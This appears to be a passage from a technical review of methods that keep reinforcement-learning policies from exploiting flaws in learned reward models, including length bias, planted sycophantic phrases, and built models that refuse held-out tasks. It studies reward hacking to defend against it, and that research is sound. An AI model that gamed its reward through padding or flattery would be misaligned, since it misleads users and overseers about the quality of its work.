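In the worked example, the penalties failed once the length rule was equally accurate in both domains. Grunenwald and colleagues tested this case by varying how much the cue's strength differed between their two training domains. Even a small difference let IRM begin to discard the cue, and a larger one usually helped more. With no difference to detect, IRM behaved like ordinary training.

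Length comes close to this case in real preference data. In the three helpfulness datasets that Le and colleagues used, the longer response is preferred in 59%, 56% and 56% of pairs. The error rate of a rule that picks the longer response has a variance of only about 0.0002 across these datasets, so a variance penalty would need to be very strong to affect it. In the three harmlessness datasets, the longer response is preferred in 43%, 38% and 34% of pairs. Including them raises the variance to about 0.0095, nearly 50 times as much.

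Adding the harmlessness data would therefore expose the cue, but removing it might not require an invariance penalty. With equal amounts of all six, the longer response wins 48% of the time, so ordinary training on the pooled data is unlikely to reward length everywhere. A flexible model could still learn to prefer long answers for ordinary questions and short ones for dangerous requests. An invariance penalty might discourage that pattern, which would be a mistake if a short refusal is the better answer.

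Some cues are shared much more widely. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) tested reward models on 69 distribution shifts. A 30-billion-parameter model trained to judge Python programming was 84% accurate on questions about American history. However, the reward models tended to favour text that a language model can easily predict because it resembles ordinary writing on the internet. Good answers about Python and about history both tend to be predictable in this way, so the 84% may overstate how well the model generalised.

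Holding out the history questions as a test domain would not have exposed the problem. Clymer and colleagues exposed it with examples in which following the instruction meant not sounding like a typical person. For instance, one prompt told the model not to answer in capital letters, even though using them would earn it $100. Reward models trained on standard instructions often preferred the response that would earn the money. On 6 of the 15 hardest shifts, even methods that used the models' internal representations did about as well as chance or worse.

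In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built an extreme version of this failure. They first trained a 1-billion-parameter model to answer as one of two characters. "Alice" answers questions marked "Distribution: A" correctly and refuses those marked "B", and "Bob" does the reverse. The questions are otherwise the same. Reinforcement learning on questions marked A raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63%, but lowered accuracy on questions marked B from 40% to zero. The reward was correct throughout, so a more accurate reward model would not have helped.

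They extended the construction to six kinds of task. A model trained on any three of them learned to refuse the other three. During training, a policy that works only on the three training tasks can earn the same reward as one that works on all six. Its losses are equal in every training domain, so neither V-REx nor IRM would penalise it. The experiments did not include an invariance penalty, but the definitions imply that such a penalty could not separate the two policies.

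The starting point then decides between them. For a simplified model that only learns how much weight to give each of several fixed policies, Barzdukas and colleagues prove that training removes every policy with less than the highest reward. Among the policies that tie for the highest, those with more weight at the start gain weight relative to the rest. A developer who relies on invariance across training domains is therefore relying on the pretrained model to favour the right rule whenever the domains do not distinguish it from a wrong one.

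Deployment data can break the tie, but unlabelled data does so only in some cases. If the policy's responses are longer than the training responses, the critic in DIAL can use length to distinguish them, so training tends to remove length from the representation. If both sets have the same range of lengths and only the link between length and quality has changed, unlabelled responses don't show the change, and someone has to label new comparisons.

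Even repeated labelling can come too late to prevent failures. In another experiment, Barzdukas and colleagues marked tasks with the years 2024 to 2027. Training on tasks from 2025 improved performance for that year, but the model still underperformed on tasks from 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 tasks fixed performance for 2026 but not for 2027. Each new year's tasks revealed only the failures that had already occurred in that year. However, the researchers designed the model to behave this way, and a model without that design may never do so.

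## Learning which features the reward should discard

Several newer methods train the reward model to split or compress its internal representation of a response and compute the score from only one part of it. The training loss determines which features can affect the score, so the developer doesn't have to sort comparisons into domains, as an invariance penalty requires, or suspect in advance that a particular feature is distorting the reward, as a length penalty requires.

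### Keeping only what predicts the preference

InfoRM, first published in 2024, applies an older idea called the information bottleneck to reward models. The bottleneck uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Write $X$ for the pair of responses, $Y$ for the label and $Z$ for the compressed representation. A 2025 extension, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, gives the objective as

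$$\max\; I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(X;Z\mid Y).$$

The first term rewards $Z$ for predicting the preference. The second penalises $Z$ for containing anything else about the text.

Neither term is practical to compute exactly, so training uses bounds on them. The network turns each response into a normal distribution, draws a random point $z$ from it, and passes the point to a small network $g$ that returns the score. The loss is

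$$-\log\sigma\big(g(z_w)-g(z_l)\big) + \beta\sum_{y\in\{y_w,y_l\}}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z\mid x,y)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big).$$

A dimension with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$ adds $\tfrac12(\mu^2+\tau^2-1-\log\tau^2)$ to the KL term. This is zero when $\mu = 0$ and $\tau = 1$, in which case the dimension carries no information about the response. With $\mu = 1$ and $\tau = 0.5$ it is 0.82, which adds 0.08 to the loss at $\beta = 0.1$. A yes-or-no feature that matches 52% of the labels can lower the preference loss by less than 0.001, too little to offset this increase. A feature that matches 70% can lower it by 0.08.

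The bottleneck should therefore remove details that happened to accompany a few preferred responses, which would help on new data. Consistent with this, InfoRM raised accuracy by 0.4 to 6.2 points on four sets of new comparisons for all four language models tested. On familiar data, accuracy changed by less than half a point in seven of eight cases.

Policies trained on InfoRM also wrote much shorter responses than policies trained on an ordinary reward model. The paper attributes this to the removal of irrelevant information, on the grounds that detail can matter to people but length itself does not. However, InfoRM's objective doesn't distinguish between the two, so length counts as relevant if it predicts the label.

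### Restraining the policy when its responses become outliers

The 2025 extension adds a penalty on the policy. GPT-4 labelled the responses that showed common signs of reward hacking, such as excessive caution, irrelevance or repetition. These responses lay far from the starting model's responses in InfoRM's compressed space. Outliers were a much less reliable sign of hacking in an ordinary reward model's representation.

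The penalty uses Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from an average while allowing for how much each direction normally varies:

$$D(z)=\sqrt{(z-m)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-m)},$$

where $m$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the starting model's responses. If these vary with a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a move of 0.5 gives a distance of 0.5 in the first direction and 5 in the second. The policy then maximises $r - \gamma D$, where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty.

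The developer can also use this distance to detect reward hacking during training. If the starting model's representations are normally distributed, $D^2$ follows a known distribution, so the developer can calculate the value that only 1% of the starting model's responses would exceed, then track the share of responses above it as training proceeds. This share stayed low early in training and rose sharply when hacking began.

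GPT-4 compared the resulting policies. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost, averaged over the four language models.

| Policy trained with | Opponent trained with | Helpfulness prompts | Harmlessness prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoRM | Ordinary reward | 47.4 | 60.4 |
| InfoRM | Ordinary reward and KL penalty | 53.6 | 0.2 |
| InfoRM and outlier penalty | InfoRM | 6.1 | 21.4 |
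| InfoRM and outlier penalty | InfoRM and KL penalty | 39.7 | 5.5 |

On harmlessness prompts, an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty did as well as InfoRM without a KL penalty, and better for two of the four language models. So compression alone left some reward hacking, which the outlier penalty reduced. The outlier penalty's large advantage over the KL penalty on helpfulness is harder to interpret, because a KL penalty set too high would also limit useful changes.

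### CausalRM

CausalRM splits the representation instead of only compressing it. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, start from the language model's representation $h$ of a prompt and response. An encoder maps $h$ to a "causal" part $z_c$ with 128 dimensions and a "non-causal" part $z_n$ with 512. The score is a weighted sum of the dimensions of $z_c$, so $z_n$ cannot affect it directly. The encoder minimises

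$$\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}+\lambda_c\,\mathrm{KL}_c+\lambda_r\,\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda_n\,\mathrm{KL}_n-\lambda_a\,\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}.$$

Each term has a different job:

- $\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, which makes $z_c$ predict the preference.
- $\mathrm{KL}_c$ is the same bottleneck as InfoRM's, applied to $z_c$.
- $\|h-\hat h\|^2$ is the error in reconstructing $h$ from both parts together. It gives the network a reason to store information that the score does not need, and $z_n$ has room for it.
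- $\mathrm{KL}_n$ limits how much $z_n$ holds.
- $\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss of a second output head that tries to predict the preference from $z_n$. The head learns to lower this loss while the encoder learns to raise it.

The last term works like domain-adversarial training, except that the extra head predicts the preference instead of the domain. The encoder therefore removes from $z_n$ anything that predicts the labels. If length predicts them, this term pushes length out of the non-causal part, and the preference loss favours encoding it in the causal part. Despite the names "causal" and "non-causal", no term tests whether a feature causes people to prefer a response.

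#### Results on mathematics

Yang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, then trained policies with PPO. The familiar problems came from the two collections used in training, and the new problems came from five other collections. The GoalRM baseline trains the reward model to represent the goal a response is working towards. The table gives percentages averaged over three runs.

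| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly, familiar | Pairs ranked correctly, new | Problems the policy solved, familiar | Problems the policy solved, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 66.9 | 80.0 |
| Ordinary | 67.9 | 83.0 | 67.8 | 83.1 |
| GoalRM | 68.3 | 82.2 | 72.5 | 88.5 |
| InfoRM | 66.1 | 82.5 | 48.0 | 49.9 |
| CausalRM | 70.1 | 85.6 | 74.0 | 89.6 |

The policy scores come from checking final answers, so they do not depend on a judge's preferences. On the familiar problems, the normalised proxy reward and the share of correct answers moved together when training used CausalRM, but diverged to some degree with every other reward model. This is direct evidence that CausalRM had a smaller proxy-reward gap.

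InfoRM ranked pairs almost as accurately as the ordinary reward model on new problems, yet its policy collapsed into writing truncated solutions that omitted the required box around the final answer. Another experiment suggests this happened because InfoRM had largely stopped responding to the most important feature, whether the final answer was correct. Changing only the boxed answer in correct solutions to a wrong one lowered the score in 86.1% of cases with CausalRM, 65.0% with the ordinary reward model and 29.1% with InfoRM.

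To show that splitting the representation helps, Yang and colleagues compare CausalRM with a version that has a single compressed representation, which is less accurate by 4.0 points on familiar problems and 3.1 on new ones. But that version's scores match InfoRM's on every dataset, and they ran InfoRM with its recommended compression weight of 0.1 and CausalRM with a weight of 0.001. If the two are the same model, some of the gain may come from lighter compression rather than from the split. Removing only the adversarial head is a cleaner test, and it lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on familiar problems and 4.1 on new ones, to below that of ordinary training.

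To test for length bias, the team grouped correct solutions by length and measured how much the average normalised score varied between groups. Because every solution was correct, the score should not vary with length. The standard deviation was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.12 for ODIN and 0.09 for a penalty on differences between length groups, even though the last two methods were given length as the feature to discard. The ordinary reward model gave markedly higher scores to short solutions. However, the labels came from checking answers, so these experiments cannot show what CausalRM does when people mistake length for quality.

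#### Results on dialogue

The dialogue experiments used human comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness. CausalRM ranked 72.3% of familiar pairs and 62.3% of new ones correctly, compared with 70.6% and 59.7% for ordinary training. Qwen3-Max, a language model, then compared the trained policies.

| CausalRM policy against | Won, familiar prompts | Lost, familiar prompts | Won, new prompts | Lost, new prompts |
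|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 54.8% | 12.1% | 51.3% | 16.1% |
| InfoRM | 45.5% | 16.9% | 38.7% | 19.5% |
| GoalRM | 42.3% | 16.1% | 31.6% | 17.8% |

Qwen3-Max comes from the same model family as the policies, but judges from two other families also preferred CausalRM's policy to every alternative. The team did not correct the win rates for length, so a shared bias toward longer answers could still affect the results.

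To test for sycophancy, Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data, and to 30% of both in the test data. Accuracy on familiar kinds of prompts fell by 11.4 points with ordinary training, 4.0 with InfoRM and 1.7 with CausalRM. If the phrase appeared independently in the two test responses, a reward model that always favoured the response containing it would lose about 9 points, so the phrase had little effect on CausalRM.

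The loss function does not explain this success. A rule that picks the response with the phrase, and guesses when both or neither have it, would match 80% of the training labels. This exceeds CausalRM's accuracy on the original data, so the preference loss would be expected to put the phrase in $z_c$. The test also concerns a stock opening rather than agreement with a user's mistaken belief, and the team did not train a policy on the altered data.

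### When theory guarantees that the bias can be removed

A stronger justification would be a proof that training recovers the right features. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) treat text as generated by hidden variables, some spurious and some bias-free. These variables are identifiable if the data determine them up to an invertible transformation. Without further assumptions they are not identifiable, because infinitely many sets of hidden variables can produce the same text.

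Their first theorem assumes that the designer can measure the spurious attribute, such as length or the presence of a phrase. Call the measurement $S$. The theorem also assumes that:

- the hidden variables determine the text, and the text determines them in return
- the bias-free variables are statistically independent of $S$
- the spurious variables change enough with $S$ that any event depending on them has a different probability for at least two values of $S$.

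The bias-free variables can then be identified as a group, and a reward that uses only these variables is counterfactually invariant to the spurious attribute. But "bias-free" here means independent of $S$, so this reward also ignores any coverage that varies with length, as does a reward trained with the independence penalty.

The second theorem uses several labellers instead of $S$. Each labeller's reward is a weighted sum of some of the hidden variables, and labellers differ in which variables they use. If the weights vary enough, the variables that all labellers use are identifiable. To conclude that these are the bias-free variables, Ng and colleagues also assume that every labeller cares about every bias-free variable and that no spurious variable influences all labellers. For example, if one labeller responds to coverage, accuracy and length, and another to coverage, accuracy and tone,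 the shared variables are coverage and accuracy.

The labellers' weights must span as many independent directions as there are hidden variables, so a representation with 100 hidden variables would require at least 100 labellers with different tastes. The theorem also assumes that each labeller's rewards are known, but preference data contain only their choices.

The experiments test only the case where the designer knows the spurious attribute. The method, CARD, trains an encoder and a decoder to reconstruct the text from hidden variables, while penalising dependence between the bias-free variables and $S$. It then trains a reward model on the bias-free variables alone. On synthetic data, where the true variables are known, the learned and true variables explained 83% of each other's variance on average.

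Two tests used text. In one, the phrase "Yes, you are right." accompanied correct answers in training. In the other, positive shoe reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. The team varied the strength of these links in the test data and recorded each method's lowest accuracy. The causal reward model in the table is the earlier method that penalises differences in reward between groups of responses.

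| Method | Planted phrase | Colour and size |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Causal reward model | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| CARD | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Random scores | 0.49 | 0.49 |

CARD was the only method that beat random scores in both tests. On the shoe reviews, a reward model trained on all of CARD's hidden variables, including the spurious ones, reached 0.55. Most of the improvement from 0.31 came from learning a new representation, since discarding the spurious variables added only 0.05. Discarding them had a larger effect on the measured bias, which fell from 0.42 to 0.15. The encoder was BERT, which is small and old by current standards, and the team did not train a policy.

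Yang and colleagues also prove an identifiability theorem, but it does not cover CausalRM as they train it. The theorem assumes several environments in which the spurious features vary while the link between the causal features and the reward stays fixed. It also assumes that the learned representation has the same distribution in every environment. CausalRM's training uses no environment labels, and no term in its loss enforces the second assumption.

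### A bias that every labeller shares

Suppose labellers prefer the longer summary in 70% of comparisons. Readers may want longer summaries, or hurried labellers may be treating length as a sign of care. If both situations produce the same comparisons, a training method that uses only the comparisons will learn the same reward in both, and that reward will be wrong in at least one, however much data of the same kind is added.

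This is the main objection to methods that use no list of biases. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves a related result in domain generalisation, that no method can learn the invariant features from data that isn't divided into domains without further assumptions or information. Choosing which predictive features to discard requires something beyond the comparisons.

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, make this objection to InfoRM in particular, arguing that general compression cannot guarantee the removal of a bias because nothing in the objective refers to it. Their method penalises the mutual information between the reward model's prediction and an attribute that the designer has to name.

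Sparsity is another possible assumption. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) computes the score as $\sum_k \theta_k\phi_k$, where $\theta_k$ is the strength of factor $k$ in a response and $\phi_k$ is the factor's weight, which is the same for all responses. Neither can be negative, and training pushes most of them towards zero. The hope is that the few remaining factors are the meaningful ones.

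We can test each assumption on the earlier summary example. Suppose every labeller judges summaries by $c + 0.5\,\ell$, where $c$ is coverage and $\ell$ is length, although readers need only coverage.

| Method | Assumption about unwanted features | What happens to the shared preference for length |
|---|---|---|
| InfoRM | They do not help to predict the label | It stays |
| CausalRM | They do not help to predict the label | It stays, and the adversarial head pushes it towards the score |
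| Sparse factors | The score can do without them | It probably stays, since a single factor can represent length |
| Outlier penalty | They make responses unlike the starting model's | It stays in the reward, but the penalty may limit padding |
| CARD, with length named | They vary with length | It goes, along with the coverage that length predicts |
| Several labellers | At least one labeller ignores each of them | It stays |

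For InfoRM, this follows from the objective. The labels depend on each response only through $c + 0.5\,\ell$, which one dimension of the compressed space can represent. A dimension that represented only coverage, with the same spread and noise, would incur the same compression penalty but predict the labels less well. Stronger compression makes the score noisier but does not change the weight of length relative to coverage.

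The outlier penalty can limit the damage because it does not rely on the labels. If the starting model writes summaries of about 45 words and the compressed space encodes length, a 120-word summary will be an outlier. However, the penalty may also apply to an unusually thorough summary, and it does not protect against faults the starting model already has, such as a confident tone in wrong answers.

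Recruiting different labellers is the most direct way to break a shared bias, but the second theorem of Ng and colleagues shows why it isn't enough. Suppose a team adds a few labellers who have time to check each summary against the post and give no credit for length. The method can then discard length, because not all the labellers reward it, but it also discards accuracy for the same reason, since the hurried labellers never check the facts.

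## Training for the worst-served group

A few careful labellers have little influence on ordinary training. If they supply 5% of the comparisons, a reward model can be wrong on most of the comparisons where they disagree with the hurried majority and still have a low average loss. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead minimises the loss on the group with the highest loss, however small that group is. A group can be a set of labellers, a source of data or a type of prompt.

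### The worst loss instead of the average

Write $R_g(\theta)$ for the average loss on group $g$. Group DRO solves

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g R_g(\theta)\;=\;\min_\theta\;\max_{\omega}\;\sum_g \omega_g R_g(\theta),$$

where the weights $\omega_g$ are at least zero and add up to one. The two forms are equal because the largest weighted average puts all its weight on the worst group. In the second form, the model trains for the worst possible mixture of the groups. If people later use it on the same groups in other proportions, its expected loss cannot exceed that of the worst group. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, use a milder version that limits how far the weights can move from each group's share of the training data.

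The training code alternates between two updates. It first multiplies each group's weight by $e^{\eta R_g}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and rescales the weights to sum to one. It then takes an ordinary training step on the weighted loss. Suppose three groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9. With $\eta = 1$, the third group's weight rises from 0.33 to 0.45 after one update, and to 0.99 after ten if the losses stay the same.

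Group DRO can remove a misleading rule without a penalty weight to tune. In the earlier example, the length rule has error rates of 10% and 30% in two domains, and the quality rule has 25% in both. Risk extrapolation needed a strong penalty to select the quality rule, but group DRO selects it because its worst-domain error is 25%, compared with 30% for the length rule. If the length rule were wrong on 10% of pairs in both domains, group DRO would keep it, as the invariance penalties would.

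Unlike an invariance penalty, group DRO does not require losses or predictions to match across groups, and making the better group worse never improves its objective. However, one difficult group can dominate training. Suppose labels in domain B are so noisy that the quality rule is wrong on 40% of pairs there and 10% in domain A, while a second rule is wrong on 35% in both. Group DRO selects the second rule, which raises the error rate in A by 25 percentage points to lower it in B by five.

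Group DRO, like the invariance penalties, has nothing to act on once a network fits every training comparison. Sagawa and colleagues, who introduced the method for neural networks in 2019, found that it therefore needed unusually strong regularisation. It also did worse than ordinary training on the DomainBed benchmark.

### Preference training for several groups

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu et al., 2024) applies group DRO to DPO. The training data labels each comparison with the group it came from, and the prompt includes that label. A policy can therefore write short handover notes for hospital staff and longer summaries for Reddit readers, whereas a strict invariance requirement would discourage varying the length by group.

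If one policy could reach the lowest possible loss for every group at once, it would minimise both the average and the worst loss. Reweighting therefore matters only when groups compete for the network's capacity or for training time, or when some have too little data. On survey data about opinions in different countries, Ramesh and colleagues report better performance for the worst-served groups and smaller differences in loss between groups. They also warn that the objective may be too conservative and reduce average performance.

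Jian and Yang found much smaller benefits. They divided preference data about emotional text into six groups by clustering similar examples, then changed the groups' proportions in the test data. For a 0.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the worst group was 76.2% with DPO and 76.8% with group reweighting. For a 1-billion-parameter model, it was 83.4% with both. Across these and four other kinds of test data, reweighting raised worst-group accuracy by an average of only 0.35 points. The standard for a good response may not differ between clusters of similar text, in which case reweighting has little to correct.

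Their full method also trains on slightly altered prompt representations and allows for wrong labels. If up to a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels might be wrong, the loss for a pair whose implicit rewards differ by $m$ becomes

$$\log(1+e^{-m}) + \varepsilon\max(m,0).$$

Plain DPO can always lower its loss by widening the difference $m$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the loss is lowest at $m = \log 19 \approx 2.94$ and rises if the model becomes more confident than that. In the test with changed proportions, the full method raised the smaller model's worst-group accuracy to 81.7%. Altering only the prompt representations raised it to 80.4%, so most of the gain did not come from the groups. These figures measure how well the policy ranks given responses, and are weak evidence of the quality of what it writes.

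Small groups also limit what any such method can learn. In Jian and Yang's convergence theorem, the error bound is roughly inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of comparisons from the smallest group, so halving the bound takes about 16 times as much data from that group.

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) presents a method that needs no group labels. It trains the reward model for the worst distribution within a fixed distance of the training data. In each batch, the code reweights the comparisons to raise the loss as much as this limit allows. If a batch has ten comparisons and the limit allows 20% of the weight to move, the comparison with the highest loss goes from a weight of 0.1 to 0.3, and the two with the lowest losses drop to zero.

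Reward models of 2 and 7 billion parameters were more accurate on average, and markedly so on reasoning, when trained this way on one large preference collection and tested on two others. But the comparison with the highest loss in a batch may be mislabelled, and the method would then give that mistake three times its usual weight. Reweighting also cannot add comparisons that nobody collected. If no labeller saw a 120-word padded summary, reweighting will not teach the reward model to give one a lower score.

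Mandal and colleagues also make the policy's training robust to changes in the prompts people send. They give more weight to prompts on which the policy earns the least reward after the KL penalty. The reward model stays fixed in this step, so its errors on the policy's new responses remain.

### Equal returns across inferred groups

Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, combined inferred groups with an invariance penalty on the policy. They were concerned that reinforcement learning raises reward quickly on easy prompts and neglects difficult ones. Their method changes PPO in three ways:

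1. The critic, the network that PPO uses to predict future reward, gets an extra output that estimates the probability that each response belongs to each group. This classifier learns to split the responses so that the groups' average returns (total rewards) differ as much as possible.
2. The policy learns to earn a high average return while keeping the groups' returns close together.
3. The KL penalty on each response depends on the probability that it belongs to the group with the highest return.

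The policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \beta_{\text{policy}}\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_M),$$

where $R_g$ is now the average return in group $g$. This is the risk-extrapolation penalty applied to returns. The reward, including its KL penalty, is

$$r(x,y) - \eta\; p(g_{\text{high}}\mid x,y)\;\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

A response with a 90% probability of being in the high-return group therefore has nine times the penalty coefficient of one with a 10% probability. This is meant to restrain the policy where it already scores well and give it more freedom where it does not. The classifier and the policy train together, so the groups change as the policy changes. The main experiments used two groups and $\beta_{\text{policy}} = 0.01$.

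The policies were 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. One reward model was trained on 161,000 human comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness, and another on comparisons of Reddit summaries. GPT-4 and human evaluators compared the resulting policies to ones trained by PPO with a fixed KL penalty.

| Prompts | Judge | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | GPT-4 | 40.4% | 33.7% | 25.9% |
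| Harmful requests | People | 38.7% | 35.5% | 25.8% |
| Helpfulness | GPT-4 | 29.5% | 63.8% | 6.7% |
| Helpfulness | People | 28.5% | 60.7% | 10.8% |
| Reddit summaries | GPT-4 | 34.1% | 48.2% | 17.7% |
| Reddit summaries | People | 37.1% | 42.7% | 20.2% |

Because GPT-4 and people agreed, this is stronger evidence of a better policy than most results on invariance. The paper's significance test adds little, because its null hypothesis is that wins, ties and losses are equally common. A method that tied half the time and won and lost a quarter of the time each could also get a significant result. GPT-4 judged that, against DPO, the method won and lost equally often on harmful requests but won more often than it lost on the other two tasks.

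Zheng and colleagues also removed each component in turn and tried group DRO on the inferred groups. The next table gives the win rate minus the loss rate against PPO with a fixed KL penalty, in percentage points, as judged by GPT-4.

| Version | Harmful requests | Helpfulness | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 14.5 | 22.8 | 16.4 |
| Variance penalty with fixed KL penalty | 6.7 | 15.4 | 8.4 |
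| Adaptive KL penalty alone | 1.0 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Group DRO on inferred groups | 9.3 | 7.3 | 3.1 |

The adaptive KL penalty did little alone, but combining it with the variance penalty improved results by about seven or eight points over the variance penalty alone. Group DRO also beat ordinary PPO, but by less than the full method did.

The number of groups also affected the results. With ten groups instead of two, the lead on harmful requests grew from 14.5 to 31.4 points, while the lead on summaries shrank from 16.4 to 7.3. The paper describes the effect of adding groups beyond three as relatively minor, but a developer who cares about one task would have to choose the number carefully.

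To test the method on unfamiliar data, the team used a different set of harmful requests and replaced Reddit posts with news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Against PPO without a KL penalty, the method lost 32.2% of comparisons on Reddit summaries but only 12.8% on news. This could mean that the method transfers well or that plain PPO transfers badly. Plain PPO is a weak baseline because, without a KL penalty, it became unstable on the dialogue data and tended to write meaningless text. The method also won more often against PPO with a KL penalty on both kinds of unfamiliar data, which is a more useful finding.

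GPT-4 was the judge for these tests and was told to assess potential harm when comparing summaries, which is an odd criterion for summaries of news articles. The human comparisons on Reddit are better evidence about summarisation because the evaluators also considered usefulness and quality.

### Equal proxy returns can still be wrong

The variance penalty compares returns that all come from the reward model. Suppose padding adds three points to the proxy reward in both groups and nothing to true quality. The proxy-reward gap grows by three points, but the variance does not change, so the penalty does not discourage padding. The method reduces the gap only if the policy exploits the reward model's errors more in one group than in the other.

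The adaptive KL penalty could narrow or widen the proxy-reward gap. A stronger penalty on high-scoring responses may restrain the policy where the reward model overrates them. But a low score can mean either that the prompt is hard or that the reward model is unreliable on such responses. In the second case, a weaker penalty gives the policy more room to exploit the reward model's errors. Zheng and colleagues report that proxy reward rose steadily with their method and that the final scores were roughly normally distributed, while plain PPO produced a long tail. Evaluators preferred the policy, but without a gold reward the experiments do not measure its proxy-reward gap.

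The penalty can also favour a lower average return. With two groups and a penalty weight of 0.1, returns of 8 and 2 have a mean of 5 and a variance of 9, so the objective is 5 − 0.1 × 9 = 4.1. Returns of 4.5 in both groups have zero variance, so the objective is 4.5. The equal returns therefore score higher, although the better group loses 3.5 points and the worse one gains only 2.5.

Group DRO would make the same choice, since that choice raises the lowest return from 2 to 4.5. But like V-REx, the variance penalty can favour lowering the better group's return even when the worse group gains nothing. With two groups, this happens once the difference between their returns exceeds $1/\beta_{\text{policy}}$, which is 10 points for a weight of 0.1 and one point for a weight of 1. With a weight of 1, the method lost to PPO with a KL penalty by 9.5 points on harmful requests and 9.6 on summaries.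 Even a weight of 0.05 turned the 16.4-point lead on summaries into a deficit of 1.9. A developer would therefore need trustworthy evaluations to choose the weight.

### When data can reveal its own groups

Inferring groups removes the need to label them, and other methods infer them differently. Sahu and Wells (2025), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, describe a 2024 method that learns a mixture of reward models by alternating between assigning preferences to models and refitting those models. It then trains the policy for the worst case across them. Its groups represent different tastes, whereas the classifier used by Zheng and colleagues detects only differences in return.

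Returns can differ for reasons unrelated to a spurious feature. The classifier sees the responses as well as the prompts, so it could separate responses that already score well from those that score badly. The variance penalty would then mostly compress the range of scores, much like the rescaling methods Fu and colleagues tested. This would be consistent with the long tail disappearing and could still improve a policy, but it would not produce invariance across domains.

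Besides their impossibility result for undivided data, Lin, Tan and colleagues proved in *ZIN* what kind of extra information is enough. It must meet two conditions:

- Once the invariant features are known, it does not help to predict the label.
- It can divide the data so that the link between each spurious feature and the label differs between the parts.

For summaries, comparisons might be grouped by how long the labeller spent on each one. If hurried labellers favour length more than careful ones do, this grouping shows that length is a spurious feature. But if careful labellers also put more weight on factual accuracy, time still helps to predict the label even when coverage and accuracy are known, which violates the first condition. A method that requires invariance may then discard accuracy along with length.

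In the same year, Chen, Xiong and colleagues proposed two criteria in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* for judging whether inferred groups are good enough to stop a classifier from relying on spurious features. They showed that existing methods can violate both. A common approach trains a model, then separates the examples it gets right from those it gets wrong. This often works in practice, but the split need not isolate the spurious feature. Their own method forms groups using tests of statistical independence and reweights the examples according to how common each label is in each group.

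These results concern classifiers. Training a policy also provides the reward model's scores, which contain information that the prompts and responses lack, but those scores come from the proxy itself. If the reward model overrates padding equally everywhere, grouping responses by score cannot show that padding adds nothing.

### The worst reward instead of the worst group

A different approach starts from Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of a proxy and treats the reward itself as uncertain. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward that has a given correlation $\rho$ with the proxy on the starting model's responses, and train the policy for the worst of them:

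$$\max_\pi\;\min_{R\in\mathcal R_\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[R].$$

All the rewards in the set have the same average and standard deviation under the starting model. The worst one has an exact formula, so the training code does not have to search for it. In the derivation, the proxy is measured in standard deviations from its average, and $L = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the factor by which training has made a response more or less common. For a reward $R$, the new policy's expected reward is the average of $L \cdot R$ under the starting model.

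The change $L-1$ has a part proportional to the proxy, whose size is the policy's average proxy reward $P$. The rest has size $\sqrt{\chi^2-P^2}$, because χ² is the average of $(L-1)^2$. Each reward in the set likewise consists of $\rho$ times the proxy plus an unrelated part of size $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. In the worst case, this unrelated part points in exactly the opposite direction to the rest of the policy's change. The gain in reward over the starting model, in standard deviations, is then

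$$\rho P - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-P^2}.$$

The worst reward is therefore low on responses that the policy has made more common than their proxy scores explain, and can be arbitrarily low on responses the starting model never produces.

In the earlier example of best-of-N sampling, with ρ = 0.8 and normally distributed proxy scores, the formula guarantees a gain of 0.54 standard deviations in true reward for N = 4, compared with 0.44 from Laidlaw and colleagues' lower bound. For N = 16 the two guarantees are almost equal, and both reach zero when $P^2 = (1-\rho^2)\chi^2$. The new formula therefore guarantees improvement over the same range as the lower bound, but it gives the exact worst case within that range, so training against it can produce a different policy.

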